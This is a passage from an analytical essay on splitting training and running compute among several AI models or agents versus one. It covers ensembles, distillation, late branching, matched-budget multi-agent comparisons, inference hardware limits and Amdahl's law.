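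These comparisons did not use equal amounts of compute. The best single model with 600 million weights was trained on the text 8 times, while each member of the first ensemble had 300 million weights and was trained on it 16 times. Training two such members therefore took about twice as much compute as training the single model, even though the total number of weights was the same.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, did match the budgets. They trained four models with 85 million weights each and one with 340 million, and budgeted for 40 passes through the same 100 million tokens. The four models' combined loss per token was 0.16 lower than the single model's. Across other sizes and shapes, four-member ensembles had a loss between 0.12 and 0.20 lower. However, they used no weight decay, the regularisation that Kim and colleagues relied on, and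 a well-regularised single model would probably have narrowed the difference.

Scarce text favours the ensemble because repetition creates errors that differ from model to model. During the first few passes a model mainly learns patterns that hold for new text as well. Later it also fits accidents of its particular training text, in a way that depends on its random starting point. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, loss on new text was lowest after about 9 to 14 passes for models of one size and then rose. In their simplified mathematical model, the error of an ensemble with E members is

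shared error + (error of one member − shared error) / E

The part that grows with repetition is mostly in the second term, so averaging reduces it and makes longer training worthwhile. Making a single model larger helped much less. In the fit by Yang and colleagues, quadrupling the number of weights lowered the loss above the estimated floor by only about 3 percent.

Kim and colleagues cite a further explanation from theoretical work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li. If any one of several features is enough to get most examples right, a single model tends to learn only one. Separately trained models may learn different ones, and the ensemble can use them all.

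Frontier developers are probably not yet this short of text, so an owner who splits a budget today shouldn't count on the advantage of ensembles. The Chinchilla study's rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per weight, which matches 200 million tokens to a model with 10 million weights. The 300-million-weight models were 30 times that size and read the text 16 times, so each took about 480 times as much compute as the rule implies for that much text. If compute grew fourfold a year while the stock of text stayed fixed, it would take more than four years to grow by that factor. The advantage of ensembles could begin well before then, and fits by Kim and colleagues at up to 1.6 billion tokens suggest that it doesn't shrink as the amount of text grows.

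### Distilling the ensemble into one model

An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, so its owner may want to compress it into a single model. Kim and colleagues did this by distillation. They trained eight models with 300 million weights each, whose averaged predictions had a loss of 3.32. They then used these models to generate about 10 billion tokens of text, and trained a new 300-million-weight model on a mixture of generated and real text. This student had a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinarily trained model of its size. It kept 83 percent of the ensemble's gain and took an eighth of the compute to run. Its loss was also lower than the estimated limit for a single ordinarily trained model of unlimited size.

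Only part of the improvement came from using eight teachers. When Kim and colleagues used a single 300-million-weight model as the teacher, the student still reached 3.43, so about two thirds of the improvement came from training on generated text alongside the real text, without any ensemble. The student of the eight also trained on about 33 billion tokens, counting repetitions, ten times as many as the ordinary model, and training the teachers took further compute. For an owner with a fixed amount of training compute, the method is much less worthwhile than one would think from the 83 percent figure.

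Distillation recovers capability, but it also undoes the split, because one set of weights now produces every answer. Any safety from having several systems is lost unless the teachers stay in use. The owner could keep them to check the student, but each teacher would be weaker than the student. If the owner trained four students instead of one, all four would still share the same teachers.

Two ways of merging models that need less compute did not work as substitutes. When Kim and colleagues averaged the weights of separately trained models, the result scored close to random guessing. Models that start from different random weights can store the same knowledge in incompatible ways. Training ten models jointly to reduce the error of their combined prediction improved on a single model by only 0.02. The models probably have to learn independently to make different mistakes.

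### Sharing the early part of training

Independent training is costly because each model has to learn the basics of language for itself. The owner could instead train one model part of the way, copy it, and continue training the copies on the remaining text in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this late branching and measured how much disagreement it costs. If R is the share of the independent models' spread that the branched models keep, b is the amount of training before the branch and T is the total, then

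1 − R = 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

Sharing the first half of training loses about 63 percent of the spread. Because the exponent is below one, the earliest shared training reduces the spread most for its length, and sharing only the first tenth loses about 31 percent. The formula can't be exact at the extremes, because models that shared all their training would be identical and lose the whole spread, while the formula gives 86 percent. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted it to their own character-level models, which had at most 170 million weights, with a single parent model at each size.

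Late branching leaves more compute for each model. If four models share the first half of training, together they need the compute of two and a half full runs instead of four, so each can have 1.6 times as much. Based on the DataDecide figures for one-billion-weight models, the extra compute lowers each model's loss by about 0.0115, while sharing the first half reduces the ensemble's spread by about 0.010. The combined prediction would be about as good either way. Each branched model would be stronger, but the models would be much more alike and so less useful for catching one another's errors.

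Branching can work better if the copies then learn different subjects. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) compared ordinary models with models split from a shared "seed" model. Split models with 125 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion weights could each beat the next larger ordinary model at the same compute, but those with 350 million could not. The benefit probably comes from specialisation, so it may disappear on tasks that need several kinds of knowledge at once.

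Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried to restore the lost disagreement by rewarding a branched model for differing from its parent. The reward made the spread 2.3 to 2.7 times as large, but it also made the models worse on average, which cancelled 93 to 106 percent of the added spread. LoRA adapters, which are small trainable add-ons to a frozen model, are a popular way to make several variants with little compute, but pairs made this way disagreed only a quarter to half as much as fully trained branches from the same point. At every size tested, pairs trained independently from the start disagreed more than the rewarded pairs and had a lower combined loss.

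## One agent against several on the same running budget

An owner can also train one model with the whole budget and divide only the running compute among several copies working as separate agents. This avoids the loss from smaller training runs, but the owner may still lose the ability that comes from using a lot of compute on one line of work, and coordinating the agents adds overhead. Many published comparisons can't measure this loss because the single agent and the group don't have the same running budget.

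### Why many comparisons mislead

A group of agents usually makes more calls to the model than one agent. Anthropic's research product, in which several Claude agents work together, did 90.2 percent better than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on the company's internal test. But Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* notes that the group used 3.75 times as many tokens. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from teamwork and how much from the extra compute.

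The simplest way to spend extra compute on a single model is to ask it the same question several times and take the most common answer, which researchers call self-consistency or repeated sampling. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) compares this with debate, using data from an earlier study by Choi and colleagues. Across 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time, and a majority vote among five copies of the model was right 74.7 percent of the time. When the five copies debated after giving those answers, which used more compute than the vote, they were right 71.5 percent of the time.

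Debate is also more expensive than the number of agents suggests, because every agent has to read what the others wrote. If K agents debate for T rounds and read only the previous round's messages, the debate takes as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

independent answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one question and answer. With five agents, two rounds and r at one half, that comes to 20. The fair opponent for this debate is a vote among 20 answers.

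Budgets rarely match exactly, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that they don't always have to. A group has shown a real gain over a particular baseline only if the baseline had at least as much compute. A baseline that did at least as well with no more compute rules a gain out. Applying this to nine published studies, he found that groups scored 4.2 points lower on average than repeated sampling or other budget-matched baselines. Groups did worse on average in eight of the studies and better in one. Of 123 comparisons in which a group had beaten a single answer, 53 no longer favoured the group once the single model could sample repeatedly. These averages cover only the designs that researchers tested, so a better design could still win.

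### The data processing argument

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect one agent to outperform several. Let Y be the right answer to a question, C the full context available to a single agent, including its own reasoning so far, and M the messages that the agents in a group pass on.

The agents write their messages from the context, so M = g(C), where g may involve some randomness. Anyone who already has C therefore learns nothing more about Y from M. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, then gives

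I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I, the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Rewriting or summarising a text can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

The lowest possible error rate for a single agent with C is also no higher than the group's. Even if the last agent in the group uses the best possible rule for turning M into an answer, the single agent could write the same messages to itself, apply the same rule and be right equally often.

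This conclusion assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. Real models overlook things in long or confusing texts. If the agent in effect works from a degraded version of C, the theorem still ranks C above both that version and M, but it doesn't rank those two against each other. A short message that keeps the right facts may therefore be more useful than a long text that the model reads badly.

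The argument also covers only information, not computation. The statement of a mathematics problem already determines the answer, but a model may need a lot of computation to find it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes of a similar theorem of his own that a limited model can improve by computing more on what it already has, and that communication is one way to use that compute. The theorem can't show whether a debate or a long chain of thought uses it better. It also doesn't apply when agents look things up, because their messages may then contain facts that were not in C.

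### Questions that need several facts

Tran and Kiela tested the argument with four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-weight Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. They used two question sets, FRAMES and the four-step part of MuSiQue, in which each answer requires linking several facts. Each system had a total budget of 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens (tokens of intermediate reasoning). The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over the four models and both question sets.

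| Design | How it works | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Reasons in a single pass with the whole budget | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Sequential | A planner lists steps and a different agent does each one | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Subtask-parallel | Agents solve separate parts at the same time | 32.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Parallel roles | Two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic each take the full question | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
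| Debate | Two agents answer and then criticise each other | 37.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Ensemble | Several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer | 28.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

At 1,000 tokens, one agent beat the best group by 3 points. At 10,000, three of the five groups had almost caught up.

The groups' lead at 100 tokens is mostly a measurement artifact. Google's interface does not strictly enforce Gemini's thinking budget, so a group that makes several calls can exceed the budget on each one. On FRAMES with a nominal budget of 100 tokens, the single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent wrote roughly 200 tokens of visible reasoning and scored 36.8 percent, while the sequential group wrote roughly 600 and scored 65.4 percent.

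At the top of the range, the agents often stopped thinking long before they reached the limit. With 10,000 tokens available on FRAMES, the single Qwen agent used 1,307 on average, the debate 4,061 and the ensemble 5,571. The single agent and the ensemble both scored 26.3 percent, and the debate scored 24.0 percent. One agent did at least as well with a quarter to a third of the compute, which rules out a gain from teamwork in that case. But the test doesn't show how well one agent would do if it used all 10,000 tokens.

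Even 10,000 tokens fit easily in a single call to any of these models, so the experiment covers the conditions where a single agent comes closest to using its context perfectly. An agent that works for hours on a software project may accumulate far more text, and the results provide little evidence about such agents.

The type of question also favoured the single agent. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) sorts tasks by how much agents must communicate when each holds part of the input. Looking up a value by its key takes almost no communication, while reasoning over several linked facts takes a lot. Both of Tran and Kiela's question sets require reasoning over linked facts.

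There were exceptions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a budget of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0 percent and a single agent scored 41.9 percent, a gap larger than the margins of error. Prompting the single agent to consider several interpretations of the question before answering raised its score to 45.5 percent, closing most of the gap.

One agent and a group also fail on partly different questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each of 1,175 MuSiQue questions twice, once as a single agent and once as a sequential group, with 1,000 tokens each time. Both systems were right on 265 questions, only the single agent on 124 and only the group on 72. The group considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes helped it find the answer but more often led it away from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the group's reasoning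 included the right answer but the group didn't report it. Always choosing the better of the two answers would have raised accuracy from the single agent's 33 percent to 39 percent, at twice the budget.

Tran and Kiela tested the assumption about context by damaging Qwen's reasoning text before the model answered. When they replaced 30 percent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still led the sequential group, 24.3 percent to 21.7 percent. At 70 percent, the group led, 22.5 percent to 20.0 percent. Masking tokens produced a weaker reversal, and deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences left the single agent ahead even at the highest level of damage. The reversal that the theory allows did occur in this test, but it took much cruder damage than a long document would cause.

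These figures also suggest how much an owner loses by giving copies separate questions and a smaller thinking budget each. Cutting the single agent's budget from 5,000 tokens to 1,000 lowered its average score only from 42.7 to 41.8 percent, though the loss was small partly because the agents weren't using the larger budget.

### Long tasks and fresh contexts

On a long task, the text in a single agent's context keeps growing. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models the choice between letting it grow and handing the work to a fresh agent with a summary. The single agent makes more mistakes as its context fills up, while the group loses information at every handoff because the summary leaves some of it out.

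The task is again a chain of steps that must all succeed, but a step's chance of failure, ε(c), now depends on the length of the context, c. Defining a step's hazard as −ln(1 − ε) lets us add hazards instead of multiplying probabilities. The paper's running example is an agent that checks a ledger, with 1,000 tokens of instructions, 400 more for each transaction and 300 for a summary. Each step has a hazard of 0.002 + 0.000005c, and each handoff has a hazard of 0.02. These figures are meant to be plausible and were not measured. They imply that a single agent's chance of failing at a step rises from about 1 percent at the start to 19 percent at the hundredth transaction. Handing off to a fresh agent after every five transactions gives the following chances of finishing without an error.

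| Transactions | One agent throughout | A fresh agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

The choice between one agent and several makes a very large difference on long tasks but hardly any on short ones. If ε didn't rise with c, handoffs would never be worthwhile, and the model would lead to the same conclusion as the data processing argument.

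Anchan and Sen then measured both costs on a real ledger task and predicted from them that a group of five-step agents would start to beat a single agent at about 10 transactions. The group did beat the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They didn't test fewer than 20 transactions, so the predicted crossover is untested. They also used only one task and one model.

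How a task is divided can matter more than whether it is divided. Anchan and Sen describe work by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which repeated sampling beat six automatic frameworks for organising agents in almost every case, often at under a tenth of the cost. But on one task with a lot of context, a division designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. Meyerson and colleagues solved a million-step puzzle without error by giving each agent one step and putting every step to a vote.

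These results are impressive, but they are weak evidence for splitting compute among several systems, because a fresh context doesn't require a second system. One agent can write itself a summary, clear its memory and carry on, and Anchan and Sen cite methods that already do this. Each handoff would have the same drawbacks and benefits as one between two systems. An owner who keeps all the compute in one system can therefore get most of this gain.

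### Agents that use tools

The largest comparison so far covers agents that search the web, edit files and run programs. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a way of organising agents and a benchmark. They used six benchmarks and nine models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. Their preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), gives the details.

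The study compared a single agent with four kinds of group. Independent agents work alone, and the system joins their outputs without a vote. In a centralised group, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. A decentralised group debates until it reaches consensus, and a hybrid group combines an orchestrator with some direct exchange between agents. The percentages in the last two columns are changes relative to the single agent's success rate, averaged over models.

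| Benchmark | Kind of work | One agent's success | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Work at a command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
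| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Across all benchmarks and groups the average change was −0.3 percent, so the average is useless as a guide to any particular task.

The extreme results come from how well the work divides. For a question about a company, one agent can read regulatory news, another can read the company's official filings and a third can assess its operations, and the orchestrator combines what they find. PlanCraft tasks are harder to divide because each action changes what the next one should be. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. The centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting, which was the only necessary assignment.

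The loss on software may be larger when agents have to work closely together. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that leading coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs. Diyi Yang, the research's senior author, attributes this to poor social intelligence rather than a lack of coding skill.

Kim, Gu and colleagues say they matched budgets at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but their other figures are hard to reconcile with that. The single agent could take at most 10 turns. The centralised group's three agents could each take three turns per round for up to five rounds, a maximum of 45 turns, not counting the orchestrator's. On average, the single agent took 7.2 turns and the centralised group took 27.7. The two had almost equal overall success rates, yet the single agent achieved three times as many successes per token.

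The groups had more turns than the single agent, which weakens the evidence for their gains much more than for their losses. Some of the 80.8 percent improvement in financial analysis may come from the extra compute, and a single agent with four times as many turns might have closed part of the gap. The losses in PlanCraft are more convincing because the groups did worse even with more turns.

### The threshold near 45 percent

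The best-known finding from this study is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of a task set. It comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. In the formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × B

where B is the single agent's success rate in standardised units. The expression becomes negative when B exceeds 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 45 percent.

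A simple model of discussion in *PACE* suggests why such a point might exist. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability x, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability y. Discussion then raises accuracy only while accuracy is below x/(x + y), because more accurate agents have more right answers to lose. If discussion corrects 30 percent of wrong answers and spoils 20 percent of right ones, it helps when accuracy is below 60 percent and hurts when accuracy is above that. A threshold of 45 percent would mean that discussion is slightly more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

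The number itself is much less certain, because the 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero and the expression could easily change sign elsewhere. Results on the same benchmark also tend to resemble one another, and there are only six benchmarks. When Kim, Gu and colleagues allowed for this, they could no longer treat the 0.236 term as a confirmed effect, though the effect of single-agent success by itself remained significant. That effect mostly reflects the fact that task sets that are easy for one agent are also easy for a group, and it doesn't show that adding agents becomes harmful.

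The threshold correctly predicted whether groups would help in 15 of 16 cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But each case rests on only 20 tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A single agent that does well on 20 tasks by luck can score above the threshold and also make the group look worse by comparison, so luck alone would produce some agreement. The average results on Workbench contradict the threshold, since a single agent succeeded 62.9 percent of the time and decentralised groups still did slightly better. The journal version calls the threshold a practical selection rule and not a universal principle, which seems right.

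The formula accounts for only about 37 percent of the variation in success rates on results left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). A version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little. The formula is better at ranking designs. It identified the best one in 87 percent of the held-out configurations, compared with 20 percent for random choice. But when Kim, Gu and colleagues tried it on three newer models, it ranked the hybrid group first each time, while a centralised or decentralised group performed best.

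### How groups amplify errors

The same study reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised groups 7.8 times, hybrids 5.1 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, taken from the records of each run, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, so they don't mean that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers.

The effect on final results is far smaller. On average, one agent failed 53.4 percent of the time, centralised groups 53.7 percent, and independent agents 63.0 percent, about 1.2 times as often as one agent. The amplification figures also had no significant effect of their own in the regression.

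The ranking still makes sense, because an orchestrator compares the agents' work before using it and can catch a contradiction or an omission. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that agents failed to refer to something they had already established in 15.8 to 25.2 percent of single-agent runs, but in 8.3 percent of runs by centralised groups. Independent agents, at 24.1 percent, showed little or no improvement because nothing in that design compares their outputs. Having the independent agents vote would have been a fairer test of what several copies can do without talking to each other.

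Checking takes compute, and the amount grows quickly with the size of the group. The study's fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with the 7.2 that one agent took. On a fixed budget, each turn would have to be very short. Mixing strong and weak models didn't help much. Centralised groups of mixed models did 12.6 points worse on average than groups of only the stronger model, and mixed decentralised groups did 2 points better.

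### Groups against repeated sampling

The most favourable evidence for groups on a matched budget comes from *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at ACL 2026, a conference on language processing. The paper tested Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. It compared repeated sampling with debate and with mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of the model propose answers, further layers of copies read and improve them, and a last copy writes the final version. Mixture-of-agents is unrelated to mixture-of-experts, a design for a single network.

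A single answer was right 64.3 percent of the time. With up to about 20 times as much compute, repeated sampling reached 68.7 percent, debate 70.0 and mixture-of-agents 71.4. Repeated sampling stopped improving at about ten answers, while mixture-of-agents was still improving at the largest size tested. A copy of the model that reads several attempts can combine them, whereas a vote can only choose among them.

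The leads of 1.3 and 2.7 points are small. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, although chance differences between the systems are somewhat smaller because they all answered the same questions. The group designs also had more settings to adjust than repeated sampling did, and Wunderlich and colleagues used the same questions to choose each method's best setting and to report its score. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran his own experiment on MMLU-Pro with another openly available model and found that neither debate nor mixture-of-agents beat repeated sampling with equal tokens. Debate scored 1.5 points lower than repeated sampling.

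The unit used to measure the budget may explain part of the disagreement. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted every token that the agents read or wrote. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated running time, which gives reading less weight because a chip can usually read a token much faster than it can write one. Tran and Kiela counted only thinking tokens, so reading didn't count toward the budget. Agents in a group spend many of their tokens reading one another's work, so budgets that are equal in one unit may favour the group or the single agent when measured in another.

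The measured gain from using several agents depends on the single-agent baseline. Mixture-of-agents gains 7.1 points over a single quick answer and 2.7 over repeated sampling, and it might gain nothing over the best possible use of the same compute by one agent. Nobody has found that best use, so every matched-budget result compares several agents with one particular single-agent method.

Encheng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*, found that a single agent produced more varied ideas than a group given the same prompts. The single agent could see what it had already suggested and avoid repeating it, whereas agents working in parallel often produced overlapping ideas.

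Wunderlich and colleagues also ran the smaller Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion weights, in all the same arrangements. Its accuracy stayed below 53 percent, even in arrangements that used more compute than a single answer from the 70-billion-weight model, which was right 64.3 percent of the time. Adding small models to a group of large ones could also lower accuracy. Three large copies in two layers scored 70.1 percent, while three large and two small copies in four layers scored 67.5 percent. In this experiment, organising small models into groups could not make up for their size, so an owner who splits only the running compute risks losing much less capability than one who splits the training compute.

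### Older models and newer ones

All of this evidence comes from models that newer ones have since overtaken. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and has no special training for long reasoning. Tran and Kiela mainly used models from 2025, with one check on Gemini 3 Pro Preview. With no limit on thinking, Gemini answered 49.1 percent of the MuSiQue questions as one agent and 48.9 percent as a sequential group, effectively a tie. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their main experiment. None of these studies includes GPT-6 Astra or any other model from late 2026.

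On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim, Gu and colleagues found that the best group did 6.7 percent better than one agent with GPT-5.2, 38.9 percent better with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 41.2 percent better with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Those figures are for the best of four group designs, chosen after the results were known, and the groups again probably had more turns. Still, they don't fit the idea that groups always become less useful as models improve, which would mean the newest models tested gained least.

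People also give better models harder tasks. At the edge of its ability, marked by METR's 50 percent time horizon, a model succeeds about half the time, which is close to the 45 percent threshold. Extra agents might therefore keep helping with these tasks however capable models become, provided the work divides like financial analysis rather than like planning in Minecraft.

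## What parallel work and pooled hardware win back

A comparison at equal token budgets leaves out time and differences in the cost of each token. In a data centre, a token costs far less to produce when the chips generate many texts at once, because a single agent, even writing nonstop, can keep only a tiny fraction of them busy. Using the whole site therefore requires running many streams of text in parallel, even if they all belong to one system.

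### Why one stream cannot use a whole data centre

A language model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip reads the model's weights from memory and does about two arithmetic operations with each. The reading takes much longer than the arithmetic, so *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple upper limit on the speed of a single stream:

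tokens per second = memory bandwidth / size of the weights

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to a model with 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes. An Nvidia A100 chip reads 2,000 gigabytes a second, so it could write about 14 tokens a second. It would use only 0.6 percent of its arithmetic capacity because it would spend nearly all its time waiting for memory. For a model a tenth of that size, *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) puts a single stream at about 145 tokens a second, while the chip's arithmetic capacity would allow around 10,000.

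Other streams can use the idle capacity. Once a chip has read a weight, it can apply that weight to the next token of many texts, which engineers call batching. *Fast and Accurate Causal Parallel Decoding using Jacobi Forcing* (2025) found that processing up to about 256 tokens at once took hardly any extra time on two newer Nvidia chips.

Adding chips does speed up a single stream at first. Each chip holds part of the weights, so together they read the whole set sooner, but they must then combine their partial results several times in every layer of the network. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models the time per token as

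2 × L × r × t × (√n − 1) + W / (n × B)

Here n is the number of chips, L the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer and t the delay of each hop between chips. W is the size of the weights and B is one chip's memory bandwidth. The second term shrinks as chips are added, but the first grows. With Erdil's figures for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 on Nvidia H100 chips, the formula gives these speeds:

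| Chips | Tokens per second for one stream |
|---|---|
| 1 (if the model fitted) | about 25 |
| 8 | about 155 |
| 26 | 234 |
| 100 | about 160 |

Adding chips beyond 26 slows the stream. Larger models can use more chips, and Erdil puts the best number for GPT-4 at 173, based on reports of its design. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, also helps. In Erdil's fuller model, it doubles the speed of a Llama model with 405 billion weights at about the same cost per token.

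Faster connections between chips raise the limit further. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, modelled newer chips with very short delays and left out software overheads. They estimated that the 405-billion-weight Llama would write 86 tokens a second for one user on 8 chips and 776 on 128, so 16 times the hardware would make it 9 times as fast. Serving as many users as they could hold, the same 128 chips would write 337,000 tokens a second in total, or 28 for each user. The 776 tokens a second for a single user is about 0.2 percent of that total.

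The waste is smaller for agents on long tasks, because each stream needs memory for its own context, which the chips must also read. In the model of Davies and colleagues, with 128,000 tokens of context per user, the output is 743 tokens a second for one user and about 16,000 for all users together. One stream still gets only roughly 5 percent of the possible output.

### A concentrated system is already many streams

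A site with 100,000 of these chips could run about 780 streams at top speed if each stream used 128 chips, the largest group that Davies and colleagues allowed. It could run far more at lower speed. A single system that uses the whole site therefore already consists of hundreds of streams or more, which must pass work to one another much as separate agents would.

If the owner divides the site among four copies of the same model, each copy still has about 195 groups of chips, and no stream runs slower. The concentrated system's only advantage in running compute is that it can put four times as many streams on one problem as each copy can, which helps only if the problem can be split among that many streams. With four separately trained models, streams would be just as fast, but each model would be weaker.

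Splitting hardware loses much more output when the shares are very small. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) estimates the cost of running DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model. On one machine, which can serve about 16 users at a reasonable speed, the cost is about $21 per million tokens. On a cluster of twelve machines, with 96 chips in total, it falls to $0.26. An owner with only 96 chips would therefore lose most of their output by giving each machine to a different system. A quarter of a large data centre contains many such clusters, so dividing the data centre four ways loses almost nothing.

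Copies of one model also have an advantage over separately trained models because they can share a batch. A chip that has just read one model's weights can't use them to generate another model's text, so four different models each need enough work to fill their own batches.

### How much faster a divided job gets

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job that can't be divided limits how much extra processors help. If a fraction p of the job can be divided equally among n agents, then by Amdahl's law the job finishes sooner by a factor of

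1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 80 percent of a job can be divided, eight agents finish it 3.3 times as fast as one. Even an unlimited number would be at most 5 times as fast, because the remaining 20 percent takes as long as before.

On fixed hardware, this gain exists only if one agent would have left chips idle. Language models easily meet this condition because a single stream leaves so much capacity unused. If one agent could use every chip, eight agents would each run at an eighth of its speed, and the divisible part of the work would take as long as before.

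The law also shows how much a split slows a job down. If a site can run 32 agents at full speed, a concentrated system that uses all of them finishes a job that is 80 percent divisible 4.4 times as fast as one agent would. If the site is split into four systems of eight agents, each finishes the job 3.3 times as fast as one agent, keeping three quarters of the concentrated system's speed with a quarter of its running compute. When 99 percent of the job can be divided, the concentrated system is 24 times as fast as one agent and the smaller system 7.5 times, so the smaller system keeps less than a third of the speed. A split therefore most slows work such as searching a huge number of documents, where more agents almost always help.

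### Team size and coordination cost

Amdahl's law leaves out the time agents spend coordinating. Suppose each additional agent adds 1 percent of the job's original length in coordination. Eight agents then finish the 80 percent job 2.7 times sooner than one, but 32 agents finish it only 1.9 times sooner. The best team has nine members, so a concentrated system would gain almost nothing on this job from having more than a quarter of the site. The 1 percent figure is invented, and the real overhead depends on how the agents are organised. A team of eight has 28 pairs that could exchange messages, while a team of 32 has 496.

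In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) ran experiments to find the best team size. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book on software projects, which warned that adding people can slow a project down. Teams of 1 to 32 agents, all running the same Kimi K2 model, built eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. As teams grew, the number of tokens per agent fell, usually reached its minimum at about eight agents, and then rose.

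That result is weak evidence that eight is the best size. Wu and colleagues divided the team's total tokens by the number of agents, so a member who did almost nothing would improve the score. The measure also leaves out how good the application was and how long it took to build. Total tokens kept rising as the teams grew, so a single agent used the least compute. A larger team would be worthwhile only if it worked faster or better, and this experiment doesn't show whether it did.

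In a separate test, Wu and colleagues measured both quality and time. They built a team in which a coordinator hands out work to specialists, and compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on five applications. The team completed 85.7 percent of the required functions and Claude Code completed 82.0 percent, with almost equal numbers of tokens. But the team took 214 seconds on average, while Claude Code took 160. One slow task caused most of that difference, but the team wasn't clearly faster on the others either, perhaps because the applications were too small for parallel work to save time.

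*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) describes how firms, too, gain from specialisation and pooled resources as they grow, until communication and management use up the gains. Another reason it gives is that firms run short of people who can't be replicated, such as good managers. This applies less to AI, because an owner can copy a good model as often as the hardware allows. But the copies still have to communicate, and they may repeat one another's work. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites a study in which about 95 percent of 4,000 research ideas from language models were duplicates.

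### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest team of AI agents that a laboratory has described in detail worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that solved it had about 10,000 agents working at once. They reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, after sending 2.7 million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens.

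If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, each wrote about 13 million tokens, or 41 a second, which is an ordinary speed for a stream that shares its chips with others. Davies and colleagues calculated that the large Llama could run a single stream at 776 tokens a second on 128 chips with current memory. At that speed, one stream would take more than five years to write as much as all the agents together. Even at 2,800 a second, the most they expected from faster kinds of memory, it would take almost a year and a half. James Tillman similarly argues in *ForeWord*, the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, that an agent that thinks for months may be overtaken by a better model before it finishes, and that spreading thought over more hardware is much easier than speeding it up.

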